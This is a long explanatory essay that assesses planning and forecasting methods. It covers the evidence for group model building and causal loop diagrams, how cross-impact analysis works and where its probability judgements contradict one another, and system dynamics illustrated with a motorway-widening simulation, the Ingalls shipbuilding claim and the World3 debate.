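Reviews of group model building mostly report benefits, but the evidence for those benefits is weak. *Group Model Building*, an early version of a 2002 review by Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, covers 81 cases. Most groups had 5 to 12 members and met for two to four workshops. The reviewers classed 67 cases as case studies, and only 14 measured results quantitatively. In more than three-quarters of the 81, the claims of success relied largely on what clients said individually or in group discussions. Few cases reported negative results, which led the reviewers to suspect a bias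 towards success stories. Clients and consultants may also try to save face by playing down failures.

Another difficulty is that the review mostly covers a longer and more demanding exercise than drawing loops. Of the 81 projects, 63 built a full quantitative model and only 18 stopped at a qualitative one. But according to *Refining the Causal Loop Diagram* (2024), applications of systems thinking often stop at the conceptual diagram.

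In their review *Recent Evidence On The Effectiveness Of Group Model Building* (2015, usually cited as 2016), Scott, Cavana and Cameron recommend that future studies compare several cases, take place in real organisations and add objective measures to surveys. Objective measures would deal with the face-saving problem. Moving away from controlled settings is harder to defend if the question is whether the diagram itself helps, because a real project also involves a skilled facilitator, hours of discussion and the attention of senior people, any of which could account for a good result.

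### Experiments on the diagram itself

McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018), in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, isolated the effect of the diagram. They had 93 third-year business students play a manager at the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine, and choose policies to improve its performance. The task was a "hidden profile", in which each member of a group starts with private information and the group can find the best answer only by combining it. The students worked alone but imagined that they belonged to a group.

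The experiment had four conditions:

- The control group received written minutes of a meeting.
- Another group built a causal loop diagram themselves.
- A third group received a finished diagram.
- The last group received a finished diagram and had full information from the start.

Neither building a diagram nor receiving one changed how much importance students attached to the critical information, how well they understood the structure of the problem, or how confident they were in their decisions.

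Among the students who built a diagram, these three measures were substantially correlated. This doesn't show that drawing loops helped anyone, because more able or more interested students might score higher on all three. Drawing may still have given students a better sense of how much they understood.

The sample was large enough to reliably detect a large benefit but not a moderate one. If the groups were about equal, each had around 23 students. With groups that size, the study had a little under a 40% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. An 80% chance requires a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that a diagram greatly improves people's understanding, but a smaller, useful improvement is still possible. Because the students worked alone, the study also did not test the benefits of discussion, which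 supporters of group model building consider central.

In *Do Causal Loop Diagrams Stimulate the Use of Information and Systems Thinking?* (2024), Veldhuis, Smits-Clijsen and colleagues gave an analysis of youth crime to fourteen police and municipal professionals who deal with such problems at work. Each participant received the analysis as a text and as a causal loop diagram, some starting with the text and others with the diagram. After each version, they thought aloud about why youth crime was rising in a neighbourhood and what an intervention would do. The researchers counted how many of the diagram's variables the participants mentioned and how often they used skills such as reasoning in loops.

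People who saw the diagram after the text mentioned more variables and used more of these skills than they had with the text alone. Those who started with the diagram did not improve significantly when they received the text. The diagram had no clear advantage as an introduction to the subject. Even with both versions, participants used relatively little of the information and few of the skills.

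Repetition alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups went through the material twice. But an even split would put only seven people in each order, so one or two talkative participants could account for much of it. Counting variables also favours the diagram somewhat, because people can read its labels aloud. Most plausibly, the text explained what the variables meant and the diagram then helped people connect them. A department can easily try this by explaining its loops in prose before showing anyone the diagram.

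Lack of training might explain why diagrams had so little effect in these experiments. Veldhuis and colleagues gave their participants minimal instruction, and someone who has just learned the notation may be too occupied with reading the diagram to think about youth crime. Older research makes this less convincing as a full explanation. Rouwette and colleagues quote a 1997 assessment that even after extensive training in modelling, people learned something but did not consider more feedback loops. An experiment that gave some participants an hour of instruction and others several days could settle this, if it had far more than seven people in each group.

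These experiments measured how well people used or understood a structure that the researchers had supplied. Even with more training for participants, they would not have tested whether the loops were real, or whether anyone caught an effect that would otherwise have surprised them. If the road department left the train loop off its diagram, its staff could understand every arrow and still not expect the train company to cut services.

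## How cross-impact analysis links uncertain events

A causal loop diagram links quantities that rise and fall, such as journey times. A plan's effects may also depend on one-off events, such as the city introducing a toll or the train company cutting its services. In cross-impact analysis, experts give each event a probability, then judge how that probability would change if any one of the others happened.

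Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the cross-impact method in 1966 and first used it in a card game called *Future*, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away to mark an anniversary (Gordon, *Cross-Impact Method*, 1994). Each card described a future event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they followed the instructions on the back of the card, such as raising the chance of event 12 by 10% and lowering that of event 53 by 15%. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, though sometimes the best move was to invest in a different event that would make it more likely.

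Cross-impact analysis filled a gap in the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Panula-Ontto (2016) explains in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis* that Delphi doesn't cover how events affect one another. In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward programmed the game on a computer, which could play it many times and count how often each event happened.

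### Building and running the matrix

An analyst starts by listing events, usually 10 to 40, and could use a futures wheel to propose them. *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (Schindler, 1979) collects other researchers' rules for choosing and wording the events. An event should matter to the decision, be uncertain, and be specific enough to check later.

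The rest of the procedure goes like this:

1. Experts estimate each event's initial probability of happening by a given year.
2. For every pair of events, in both directions, they answer the question "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" The answers fill a matrix with a row for each event that occurs and a column for each event it affects.
3. The analyst converts the probabilities to odds, p/(1 − p), and divides the new odds by the initial odds to get an odds ratio. A second set of ratios covers what happens if event m does not occur.
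4. A computer picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The event occurs if the number is below its probability.
5. The computer multiplies the odds of the other events by the matching ratios.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has decided every event, which completes one play.
7. After many plays, the share in which an event occurred becomes its final probability.

Suppose the road department considers three possible events in the ten years after the wider motorway opens: the city introduces a toll (20% likely), the train company cuts services (40%), and rush-hour speeds fall back to today's level (60%). The experts think a toll would lower the chance of train cuts to 20% and the chance of renewed congestion to 30%. Train cuts would raise the chance of congestion to 80%.

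In one play, the computer might pick the toll first and draw 0.71, so there is no toll. The chance of congestion without a toll follows from the experts' figures:

(0.60 − 0.20 × 0.30) / 0.80 = 0.675.

The same calculation gives a 45% chance of train cuts. The computer picks the train cuts next and draws 0.33, so they happen. The odds of congestion are now 0.675/0.325, or about 2.08. The ratio for train cuts is (0.80/0.20) / (0.60/0.40), or about 2.67. Multiplying the two gives odds of 5.54, or a probability of 85%. The next draw is 0.52, which is below 0.85, so the congestion returns. The next play may take the events in a different order and end differently.

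Early researchers recommended more than a thousand plays, according to Schindler, but some demonstrations used as few as 20. One study concluded that the averages settle after about 50. Fifty plays are too few to detect small effects, because the standard error for an event with a 30% chance is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 plays. Modern computers can easily run far more than 1,000 plays, so this sampling error mainly affects old results.

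To test a plan, the analyst changes the probabilities it would directly affect, or adds the plan as a new event, and runs the matrix again. The differences from the first run are the plan's estimated effects. If an effect is surprising, the analyst can trace the chain of events behind it through the matrix.

### Judgements that contradict one another

Experts can estimate an event's initial probability by assuming that none of the other events will happen, or by allowing for the possibility that they will. In the second case, the first run should return roughly the probabilities that the experts started with. Gordon attributes any difference to inconsistent judgements or to combinations of events that pairwise estimates leave out. Schindler suspects that people allow for the other events, but incompletely and unsystematically. If so, the computer may count some influences twice.

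The laws of probability restrict the second kind of estimate. Suppose event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m has a probability of 0.60. In 100 imagined futures, n happens in 50 and m in 60, so they must happen together in at least 10 futures and at most 50. The probability of n given m therefore lies between 10/60 and 50/60, or 0.17 and 0.83. In general,

(P(n) + P(m) − 1) / P(m) ≤ P(n given m) ≤ P(n) / P(m),

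with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. An expert who answers 0.90 has to change either that answer or one of the initial probabilities. Gordon considers what people learn from resolving such conflicts one of the method's main benefits.

But judgements can pass this test and still be inconsistent. Gordon illustrates the method with a matrix of four events, whose initial probabilities are 0.25, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.50. He puts the probability of event 1 given event 2 at 0.60, which is acceptable because it may be anything up to 0.625. He puts the probability of event 2 given event 1 at 0.50, which is acceptable because it may be anything at all. Yet arithmetic on these figures produces two different probabilities that both events occur:

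- Starting from event 2: 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24
- Starting from event 1: 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125

The same arithmetic on the other five pairs gives these results:

| Pair of events | Both occur, starting from the first | Both occur, starting from the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375 |
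| 2 and 4 | 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275 |

All 12 judgements in the matrix pass the test, but the two calculations disagree for all six pairs. The test compares each judgement only with the initial probabilities, not with the judgement in the opposite direction. It is also weak for unlikely events, which planners often want to be warned about. For two events with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20, which Gordon uses in another example, the probability of the second given the first can be anything from 0 to 1.

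### Causes or evidence

Supporters can reply that the entries are causal impacts, not conditional probabilities. On this reading, an expert judges how much one event, if it happened first, would change the chance of another.

The motorway shows why somebody might prefer this. A toll would reduce the chance of congestion from 60% to 30%. If congestion returned first, it would raise the chance that the city introduces a toll, perhaps from 20% to 30%. These judgements are sensible together and describe a balancing loop, but they can't both be right as conditional probabilities. If congestion is half as likely with a toll, then somebody who learns that congestion has returned should halve their estimate of the chance that the city has a toll, from 20% to 10%.

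Gordon's example about the future of the chemical industry contains a similar pair. Rapid growth in the use of plastics raises the chance of government intervention from 20% to 30%, because people demand more protection. Government intervention lowers the chance of rapid growth from 15% to 10%.

Turoff and Bañuls (*Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, 2011) defend the causal reading by comparing it to quantum mechanics, where they say estimates of causal relationships don't follow the ordinary rules of probability either. The toll example is a better defence because it gives a practical reason for the two directions to differ.

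However, this reading gives up the ordinary rules of probability. Schindler points out that those rules provide a test of consistency, a way to repair inconsistent estimates and a model for the calculation. The limits of 0.17 and 0.83 no longer apply, and neither does the equation that gave a 67.5% chance of congestion without a toll. Experts would therefore also have to estimate the effect of each event not happening, which means 180 judgements instead of 90 for ten events. The order of events also matters, since a cause has to come before its effect, but the computer chooses the order at random.

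### What random ordering does to the answers

Gordon's example from the chemical industry has five events that might happen by 2000. He ran two tests, first treating it as certain that computers would do much of the industry's research, and then that the government would intervene. The experts expected these changes to affect another event in six cases. The "halfway" column is calculated from Gordon's figures.

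| Certain event | Affected event | Initial | Experts' judgement | Halfway | Result of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer research | Industry expands into textiles | 10% | 15% | 12.5% | 12% |
| Computer research | Returns on conventional research decline | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Intervention | Use of plastics grows sixfold | 15% | 10% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Intervention | Computer research | 25% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
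| Intervention | Industry expands into textiles | 10% | 7% | 8.5% | 9% |
| Intervention | Returns on conventional research decline | 20% | 40% | 30% | 29% |

Each result is within one percentage point of the halfway mark. Random ordering would produce this pattern, because in about half the plays the computer determines the affected event's outcome before it reaches the certain event, which then has no influence. In the other half, the experts' judgement applies.

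The experts thought intervention would raise the chance of declining returns to 40%, but the cross-impact run put it at 29%. If the 40% is a conditional probability, it is already the figure the analyst needs, and the run should not have lowered it. If it is a causal impact, 29% makes sense only when intervention is as likely to come after the decline as before it. A department testing its own road scheme usually knows that the scheme comes first, so the analyst can fix the problem by always deciding whether the scheme goes ahead before deciding the other events.

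Indirect effects also had little influence on the results. Panula-Ontto considers these effects the interesting part of the analysis because a long chain might cancel or reverse an effect that looks important. In Gordon's example, chains of two or more links seem to have changed the results by about a percentage point at most. Stronger links could produce larger indirect effects, but a planner should check that the final probabilities are more than a weakened version of what the experts already said.

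According to Schindler, the researcher Selwyn Enzer proposed a simpler way to use the matrix. The analyst ignores plus and minus signs and adds up the impacts in each event's row to find the most influential event. In the chemical example, the changes in probability add up to 50 percentage points for declining returns, 38 for intervention, 20 for computer research, 15 for plastics and 10 for textiles. Neither of Gordon's tests involved declining returns, the most influential event. This calculation needs no simulation and could help a department decide which events to examine first.

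### Too many judgements, with some still missing

A matrix of n events needs n² − n judgements about pairs. Ten events need 90 and 40 events need 1,560, which would take 26 hours at one minute each. Gordon warns that experts are likely to tire before they finish. Their later answers may also be less careful.

Even a complete matrix leaves out interactions among three or more events. Suppose the city introduces a toll and the train company also cuts services. The method combines the two odds ratios, which gives odds of congestion of

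1.5 × 0.286 × 2.67 = 1.14, or a probability of about 53%.

But the toll may work mainly by persuading commuters to take the train. If the trains have gone, most of them may pay the toll and keep driving, so the true chance could be close to the 80% the experts gave for train cuts alone. Nobody asked the experts about this combination. Asking how every pair of events would affect each other event would add 360 questions for ten events and 29,640 for forty. Gordon accepts that such interactions may be important, but says collecting the judgements would become far more complicated.

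A forgotten event has no influence on the results. Turoff and Bañuls try to allow for this by giving each event an extra term for influences outside the model. In their example, Turoff made about 196 estimates for an 18-event model of whether software projects succeed, and the extra terms accounted for 9% of all influence. That figure comes from Turoff's own estimates, so he can't use it to detect an event he never thought of.

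Using more experts helps only if they have different blind spots. Schindler mentioned reports in 1979 that the rapid deterioration of the situation in Iran had surprised the entire American intelligence community. If the same people had filled in a matrix a year earlier, they would probably have missed it too.

Adding influences together can also produce too much certainty. In Turoff and Bañuls's model, the chance that maintenance costs greatly exceed the estimates starts at 60%. It rises to 99.5% in the first step of the simulation for an organisation that prefers ready-made software, has no separate evaluation unit, doesn't expect its managers to understand computers, and doesn't work in technology. These traits probably overlap. An organisation may buy ready-made software because its managers know little about computers. If so, the model counts largely the same weakness twice.

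### Later versions of the method

Researchers have developed many variants, partly to reduce the number of judgements or to deal with inconsistent ones. Panula-Ontto compares several of them.

| Method | What experts provide | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Initial probabilities, and the probability of each event if another does or does not occur | Corrected probabilities, and a probability for each scenario |
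| KSIM | Strength of the links between quantities | Changes in each quantity over time |
| MICMAC | Strength of the links between factors | The most influential factors, without probabilities |
| BASICS | Initial probabilities and scores for impacts | Scenario probabilities |
| AXIOM | Initial probabilities for several possible outcomes, with rules for adjusting them | Updated probabilities, with some allowance for timing |

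Panula-Ontto, who developed AXIOM, says that in his experience people rarely use cross-impact methods or understand them well. He suggests that poor documentation and a lack of practical software may be the reasons.

In 2006, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published cross-impact balances, a method that uses scores instead of probabilities. Each factor has a few possible states, and experts score how strongly each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of another, often from −3 to +3. A scenario contains one state of each factor. For each factor, the analyst adds up the scores that every possible state receives from the rest of the scenario. The scenario is consistent if none of its states scores lower than an alternative state of the same factor.

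Take a scenario with no toll, reduced train services and a free-flowing motorway. Suppose experts score the lack of a toll at −1 for free-flowing traffic and +1 for congestion, and reduced services at −2 and +2. Free-flowing traffic then totals −3 and congestion +3, so the scenario is inconsistent. The department would learn that the future it prefers doesn't fit its experts' assumptions. But the check compares scenarios only with experts' judgements, so a consistent scenario can still be unlikely.

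Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, acknowledge that methods without probabilities are easy to use, but note that analysts can't combine them with probabilistic risk analysis. Their own method, developed at Aalto University in Finland, keeps the probabilities and repairs the contradictions. Experts estimate how many times more likely event a becomes when they know that event b occurs:

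C = P(a given b) / P(a).

This multiplier must be the same in both directions, so each pair of events needs only one judgement. For events 1 and 2 in Gordon's four-event matrix, it would be 0.60/0.25 = 2.4 in one direction and 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 in the other, which immediately shows that the estimates are inconsistent.

Experts can still choose multipliers that don't fit together. In Roponen and Salo's example about electricity on an invented island, reasonable-looking judgements about nuclear power and renewables lead to probabilities that add up to 1.014 instead of 1. Their software therefore looks for a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of outcomes. It keeps the initial probabilities fixed and minimises the squared differences from the experts' judgements about pairs. All forecasts from this distribution are then consistent with one another.

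Researchers tried the method with experts on 3D printing and its use by the Finnish Defence Forces up to 2035. The model had 11 factors with three outcomes each, which makes 3¹¹ = 177,147 scenarios, and a laptop calculated their probabilities in 3.9 seconds. It gave a 41% chance that 3D printing would have little importance for spare parts in both peacetime and a crisis. The experts' separate estimates were 70% for peacetime and 45% for a crisis. Multiplying these would have given about 32%, so the links between factors noticeably raised the probability.

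In the model, printed spare parts also had almost no chance of playing a major role if the forces had very few printable designs. Roponen and Salo conclude that the forces should start collecting designs early if they want to print parts. The advice is sensible, but a logistics expert could probably have given it without a model.

The probabilities of complete scenarios need more caution. Judgements about every pair of outcomes in this model would provide 495 multipliers, far too few to determine 177,147 scenario probabilities. Many distributions may fit the judgements equally well, and the software selects one in which all scenarios are close to equally likely. The probability reported for a single detailed scenario therefore depends partly on this default.

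The Aalto method is also limited, especially for judging plans, because its multipliers measure whether events tend to occur together, whatever the reason. Roponen and Salo give the example of a heat alarm and a smoke alarm in the same building, which often go off together although neither triggers the other. Hearing the smoke alarm is a reason to expect the heat alarm to sound, but pressing the smoke alarm's test button is not.

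Carrying out a plan changes events, so its effects can't be read directly from which events tend to occur together. If cities tend to introduce tolls where traffic is already terrible, experts may correctly judge that tolls and congestion go together, and a careless reader of the model would conclude that a toll makes congestion worse. The department needs to ask what a toll would cause, even if it uses the Aalto method to keep the other probabilities consistent.

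### Comparisons with real events

The Central Intelligence Agency set up small teams in 1973 to try unfamiliar methods of political analysis, after its director, William Colby, asked for experiments. Heuer (1978), in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, reports that the teams first tested cross-impact analysis by forecasting events in Rhodesia, where a white minority government was fighting a guerrilla war. The agency's country analysts received the method very well. Heuer, who led the division responsible, thought it had considerable promise for dealing with complex interactions.

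Heuer does not compare the forecasts with what happened. Analysts were often sceptical or hostile towards the division's projects at first but typically came to call them interesting and worthwhile, so their approval is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate. The division did examine the predictions of another model, which estimated the potential for political violence in Thailand, Argentina and Ethiopia. Experts updated their estimates every month for six months, and Heuer describes the results as mixed.

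Schindler tried cross-impact analysis on an imaginary crisis in South Asia, so there was no real outcome to check the results against. He found many of the claims for the method plausible but wanted data from experiments or real applications before judging its usefulness. Fifteen years later, Gordon still called it an "unproved" assumption that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones.

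Researchers could now use some old studies to test whether the cross-impact calculation makes experts' forecasts better or worse. *Quantitative Approaches To Political Intelligence* (Heuer, 1979) includes a chapter on the Rhodesia forecast, and the country became independent as Zimbabwe in 1980. Gordon also mentions a 1974 study for the Paris airport authority about events that might affect air traffic up to 1990. If the original matrices survive, researchers could compare both the experts' initial probabilities and the computer's adjusted ones with what happened.

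## How system dynamics simulates feedback over time

Cross-impact analysis deals with whether an event happens, but many of the important changes a road scheme brings are gradual. In system dynamics, the analyst writes equations that set the strength of each loop and the length of each delay, and a computer calculates every stock and flow in short time steps.

For every stock, the computer repeats one calculation:

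new stock = old stock + (inflow − outflow) × length of step

The analyst has to write a rule for each flow. If the rule for a flow depends on the stock it fills or drains, the two form a feedback loop. Modellers often represent a delay as an extra stock. For example, households that have decided to move farther out but haven't yet found a home can be a stock. They leave that stock when they move, and only then do they add to the traffic.

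### Simulating the wider motorway

Suppose the commuter motorway has two lanes in each direction, both full at rush hour, and the department adds a third. Capacity each way rises from 4,000 to 6,000 vehicles an hour. The stock is regular rush-hour traffic, V, which changes only when people start or stop driving. Each year, enough people start driving to close a fifth of the gap between traffic and capacity. These figures are invented.

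change in V per year = (6,000 − V) / 5

| Year | Traffic at the start | Unused capacity | Traffic added during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 1,600 | 320 |
| 3 | 4,720 | 1,280 | 256 |
| 4 | 4,976 | 1,024 | 205 |
| 5 | 5,181 | 819 | 164 |
| 6 | 5,345 | 655 | 131 |

This is a simplified version of the driver loop. It passes Richardson's test for a balancing loop, because more traffic means a smaller inflow.

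Drivers don't wait until the end of the year to respond, so yearly steps are slightly wrong. As the steps get shorter, the results approach an exact formula:

V(t) = 6,000 − 2,000 × e^(−t/5)

After five years the formula gives 5,264 vehicles an hour, compared with 5,345 for yearly steps and 5,283 for quarterly ones. Long steps can produce nonsense. A single ten-year step would add 4,000 vehicles and put 8,000 on a road that can carry 6,000, an overshoot that comes entirely from the arithmetic. A modeller can check for such errors by halving the step and seeing whether the results change.

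According to the formula, traffic uses 67% of capacity when the new lane opens, 88% after five years and 95% after ten. The formula's time constant is five years, the time traffic takes to close about 63% of the gap between traffic and capacity. Traffic fills half of the new space in three and a half years.

Adding the department loop would make capacity a stock too. If the department starts planning another widening whenever use passes 90%, it will start planning about six years after the new lane opens.

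### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes that traffic eventually fills the road, so it isn't evidence that congestion will return. The assumption matches Duranton and Turner's city-wide result, which may not hold for a single road. The next table shows the share of the motorway's capacity that traffic uses under three assumptions.

| Assumption | At opening | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
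|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic fills all the new space, with a time constant of 5 years | 67% | 88% | 95% | 99% |
| Traffic fills all the new space, with a time constant of 10 years | 67% | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| Traffic fills half the new space, with a time constant of 5 years | 67% | 77% | 81% | 83% |

Both of the lower rows describe drivers who respond less. If drivers respond more slowly, congestion comes back later, but if fewer of them respond at all, some of the new space stays free.

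The system boundary also matters, because a model of the motorway alone would miss the benefit of lighter traffic on other roads. Suppose a parallel road carries 3,000 vehicles an hour, its full capacity, and half of the motorway's new traffic comes from it. If nobody replaces the drivers who leave, traffic on the parallel road falls to 2,368 vehicles an hour after five years and 2,135 after ten.

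But free space on the parallel road may attract new drivers too. If they close the gap there with the same five-year time constant, the equation for its traffic, P, is

change in P per year = (3,000 − P) / 5 − half of the motorway's new traffic that year.

Traffic on the parallel road then falls to 2,632 after five years, but rises to 2,729 after ten and 2,927 after twenty. The relief is greatest five years after opening, so evaluators that year could mistake a temporary benefit for a lasting one. Even the temporary relief may be overestimated, because Duranton and Turner found little relief on other roads.

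### Why a good fit to the past is not enough

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output matches past data. The department could count vehicles for five years and then look for the time constant and final traffic level that best fit the counts. But quite different models may fit. In the table below, traffic in the first model slowly fills the whole road, with a time constant of ten years, while traffic in the second quickly fills half the new space, with a time constant of four years.

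| Years after opening | Slow response, whole road fills | Quick response, half the new space fills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,190 | 4,221 |
| 2 | 4,363 | 4,393 |
| 3 | 4,518 | 4,528 |
| 4 | 4,659 | 4,632 |
| 5 | 4,787 | 4,713 |
| 10 | 5,264 | 4,918 |
| 20 | 5,729 | 4,993 |

The models differ by less than 2% in each of the first five years, which could easily be within the error of a traffic count. After twenty years, the motorway is 95% full in the first model and 83% full in the second. A third model, in which the extra traffic comes from population growth rather than the new lane, could match the same five years, so the department could have a model that fits the data well but gets the cause wrong.

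In a sensitivity test, the modeller changes the parameters and runs the model again to see which ones affect the answer. Here the test would show that the final traffic level matters much more in the long run than the time constant, so the department should study the traffic level first. Changing the parameters can't reveal a missing loop, however. For example, a model that leaves out suburban development won't show its effects, whatever time constant the modeller chooses.

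Validation, which checks a model against evidence not used to build it, is a harder test. The department could calibrate both models on the first five years and compare their year-ten forecasts, which differ by about 7%, with actual traffic that year. This requires waiting, and it still wouldn't rule out a third model that happens to match the same figure.

Modellers disagree about how much weight to give historical data. Featherston and Doolan count this disagreement among the pertinent criticisms of the field in *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics*. Sterman argues in *All Models Are Wrong* that modellers need to be humble about the limits of their knowledge, and he has called ignoring numerical data "sloppy and lazy".

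### The Ingalls shipbuilding claim

In the 1970s, Ingalls Shipbuilding ran over budget and behind schedule on two multibillion-dollar programmes for the US Navy. It claimed $500 million, arguing that the Navy's delays and design changes had disrupted the work.

A design change can cost far more than the changed part because workers may have to redo finished sections or work out of order, which leads to more mistakes. A shipyard also makes mistakes of its own, and its accounts may show only that the work took too many hours, not why. *Naval Ship Production* (Cooper, 1980) describes a simulation model that the shipbuilder Ingalls used to diagnose the causes of its overruns and calculate the cost of the disruption the Navy was responsible for. Cooper led the model's development at the consultancy Pugh-Roberts Associates.

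A simplified example with invented figures shows how a simulation can separate the two causes. A yard has 1,000 tasks to complete and gets 80% of them right each time, so it has to redo a fifth of the work, then a fifth of that, and so on. The total is 1,000/0.8 = 1,250 tasks. The Navy's changes then add 100 tasks and cause enough disruption to lower the success rate to 70%, which brings the total to 1,100/0.7, or about 1,571. The difference between the runs with and without the changes is about 321 tasks, more than three times the 100 shown in the new drawings.

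The answer also depends on how well the yard would have worked without the Navy's changes. If the yard made no mistakes of its own, and the changes lowered its success rate from 100% to 90%, the total would be 1,100/0.9, or about 1,222 tasks, and the changes would account for 222 extra tasks, not 321. The other 99 arise only because the Navy's changes and the yard's errors occur together, and either side could argue that the other should pay for them.

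In June 1978 the Navy settled out of court for $447 million, about 89% of the claim. According to *Naval Ship Production*, the model was the basis for at least $200–300 million of this. The System Dynamics Society's *Litton Wins $500M Settlement in Shipbuilding Project Dispute* gives the settlement as $500 million, the amount Ingalls had claimed.

The Navy had strong reason to look for faults in the model, so its willingness to pay is a better endorsement than a satisfied client's. But a settlement also reflects the cost and risk of going to court, and nobody can build the ships again without the design changes to check whether the model divided the blame correctly. The published account also comes from the model's developer. Both sides already knew about the costs, so the case is evidence that system dynamics can help explain an overrun, but not that it can predict one.

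### World3 and its critics

The most famous system dynamics model, World3, simulates the whole world from 1900 to 2100. A team at MIT led by Dennis Meadows built it for the Club of Rome, a private research organisation, and presented 12 runs of it in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The model has five linked sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more industrial capital allows more investment, which adds to the capital.

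In the standard run, which assumes no major change in policy, industry has to put more and more capital into extracting scarce resources. This leaves less for food, services and new investment, so industrial output and food production fall, and population follows. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* describes a run in which the team doubled the initial resources. Industry grew larger, and runaway pollution caused the collapse instead. Only a run in which people chose smaller families and limited industrial output avoided a decline.

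Doubling the resources helps so little because consumption grows exponentially. If consumption rises by 3.5% a year, it doubles about every 20 years, so a stock twice as large lasts at most 20 years longer.

The economist William Nordhaus first attacked this kind of modelling in 1973, when he criticized Forrester's earlier world model, on which the MIT team based World3. He complained that none of its relationships came from actual data, and he plotted its assumption about birth rates against real figures to show that the two disagreed. Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), by Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, recounts the reply. Forrester and colleagues said Nordhaus had plotted only the effect of living standards, while other influences on birth rates had also changed in the real data. When they ran the whole model, its birth rates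 followed the same general pattern as the real ones.

Forrester was right that a single arrow in a diagram needn't by itself match data in which several things change at once. But many models could reproduce the general pattern of how birth rates change as countries get richer, so matching that pattern was an easy test.

Nordhaus (1992) makes a stronger case in *Lethal Model 2*, a review of *Beyond the Limits*, the team's 1992 sequel. He describes World3 as a set of difference equations that calculate about 150 variables from their values in the previous step, much like the yearly motorway table. He objects that the team did not estimate the equations statistically, and that the model has no ongoing technological change and doesn't let abundant inputs replace scarce ones such as land.

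To show how much the last point matters, Nordhaus builds a much smaller model of economic growth. With his estimates of how much labour, capital, land and resources contribute to output, it comes to

g = 1.25h − 0.25n − 0.125μ,

where g is the growth of output per person, h is the rate of technological progress, n is population growth, and μ is the share of remaining resources used each year. He sets n at 1% and μ at 0.5%. Without technological progress, output per person falls by 0.31% a year, or about 27% over a century. If progress runs at 1% a year, the lower end of its historical range in rich countries, output per person grows by 0.94% a year and reaches about two and a half times its original level. The break-even point is only 0.25% a year.

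This is also why the team's sensitivity tests didn't impress him. He thought the team was bound to pull "dead rabbits" out of a hat that contained "nothing but dead bunnies". Doubling the resources or the farm output changes the size of a limit but doesn't add the missing mechanism.

Nordhaus's small model also builds in its conclusion, by assuming that other inputs can always make up for scarce land and resources. He accepts that decline would follow if an essential input had no substitute and technology did not reduce the need for it. Each model's results therefore follow from its assumptions about substitution and technology, and Nordhaus concludes that only evidence about the real economy can settle the matter.

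Cole, Freeman, Jahoda and Pavitt published another early critique, *Models of Doom*, in 1973. Herrington (2021) reports in *Update to limits to growth* that they thought World3 gave too little credit to people's ability to invent solutions, and that they judged it inadequate by the standards of linear modelling. Sterman later replied that those are the wrong standards for a system dynamics model. According to Bardi, Cole found in his chapter on the data that some of it was insufficient for the model's purposes, but he never claimed, as Nordhaus did, that there was none. Allen (1975) concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique published by the research organisation RAND, that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable their model was as a policy tool.

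The World3 team answered the point about invention by citing other runs. In several of these, the team assumed technological progress well above historical rates, and output still declined unless people's priorities also changed. In the 2004 version of the high-technology run, progress reaches 4% a year, but the rising cost of the technology eventually causes declines. This is a fair answer to the charge that the team ignored technology, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because the result depends on how expensive the modellers assume the technology will be.

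Other researchers found in the 1970s that fairly small changes to World3's parameters could alter a run considerably. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, later repeated their changes and confirmed this, but every run still overshot and collapsed. The pattern's robustness to those changes doesn't address Nordhaus's main objection, which was to the equations.

### Comparing World3 with later data

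Turner (2008) compared three of the 1972 runs with 30 years of data and found that the standard run fitted best. The runs were published before those decades began, so this is much closer to a real test than calibration is. But the standard run's steep decline starts only around 2030, so Turner could check mostly growth, which extending 1960s trends might have predicted about as well.

Herrington repeated the exercise with a recalibrated version of the model from 2004. She compared four runs with data on ten variables, using three measures: the gap between model and data in the latest year, the gap in their rates of change, and the average error over time. A run counted as the closest fit for a variable only if it stayed within 20%, 50% and 20% on these measures, respectively. Tied runs each received a point. Two variables had no qualifying run.

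| Run | What happens later | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Resource depletion causes a collapse | 4 |
| Doubled resources | Pollution causes a collapse | 6 |
| High technology | Rising costs cause moderate declines | 7 |
| Stabilised world | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

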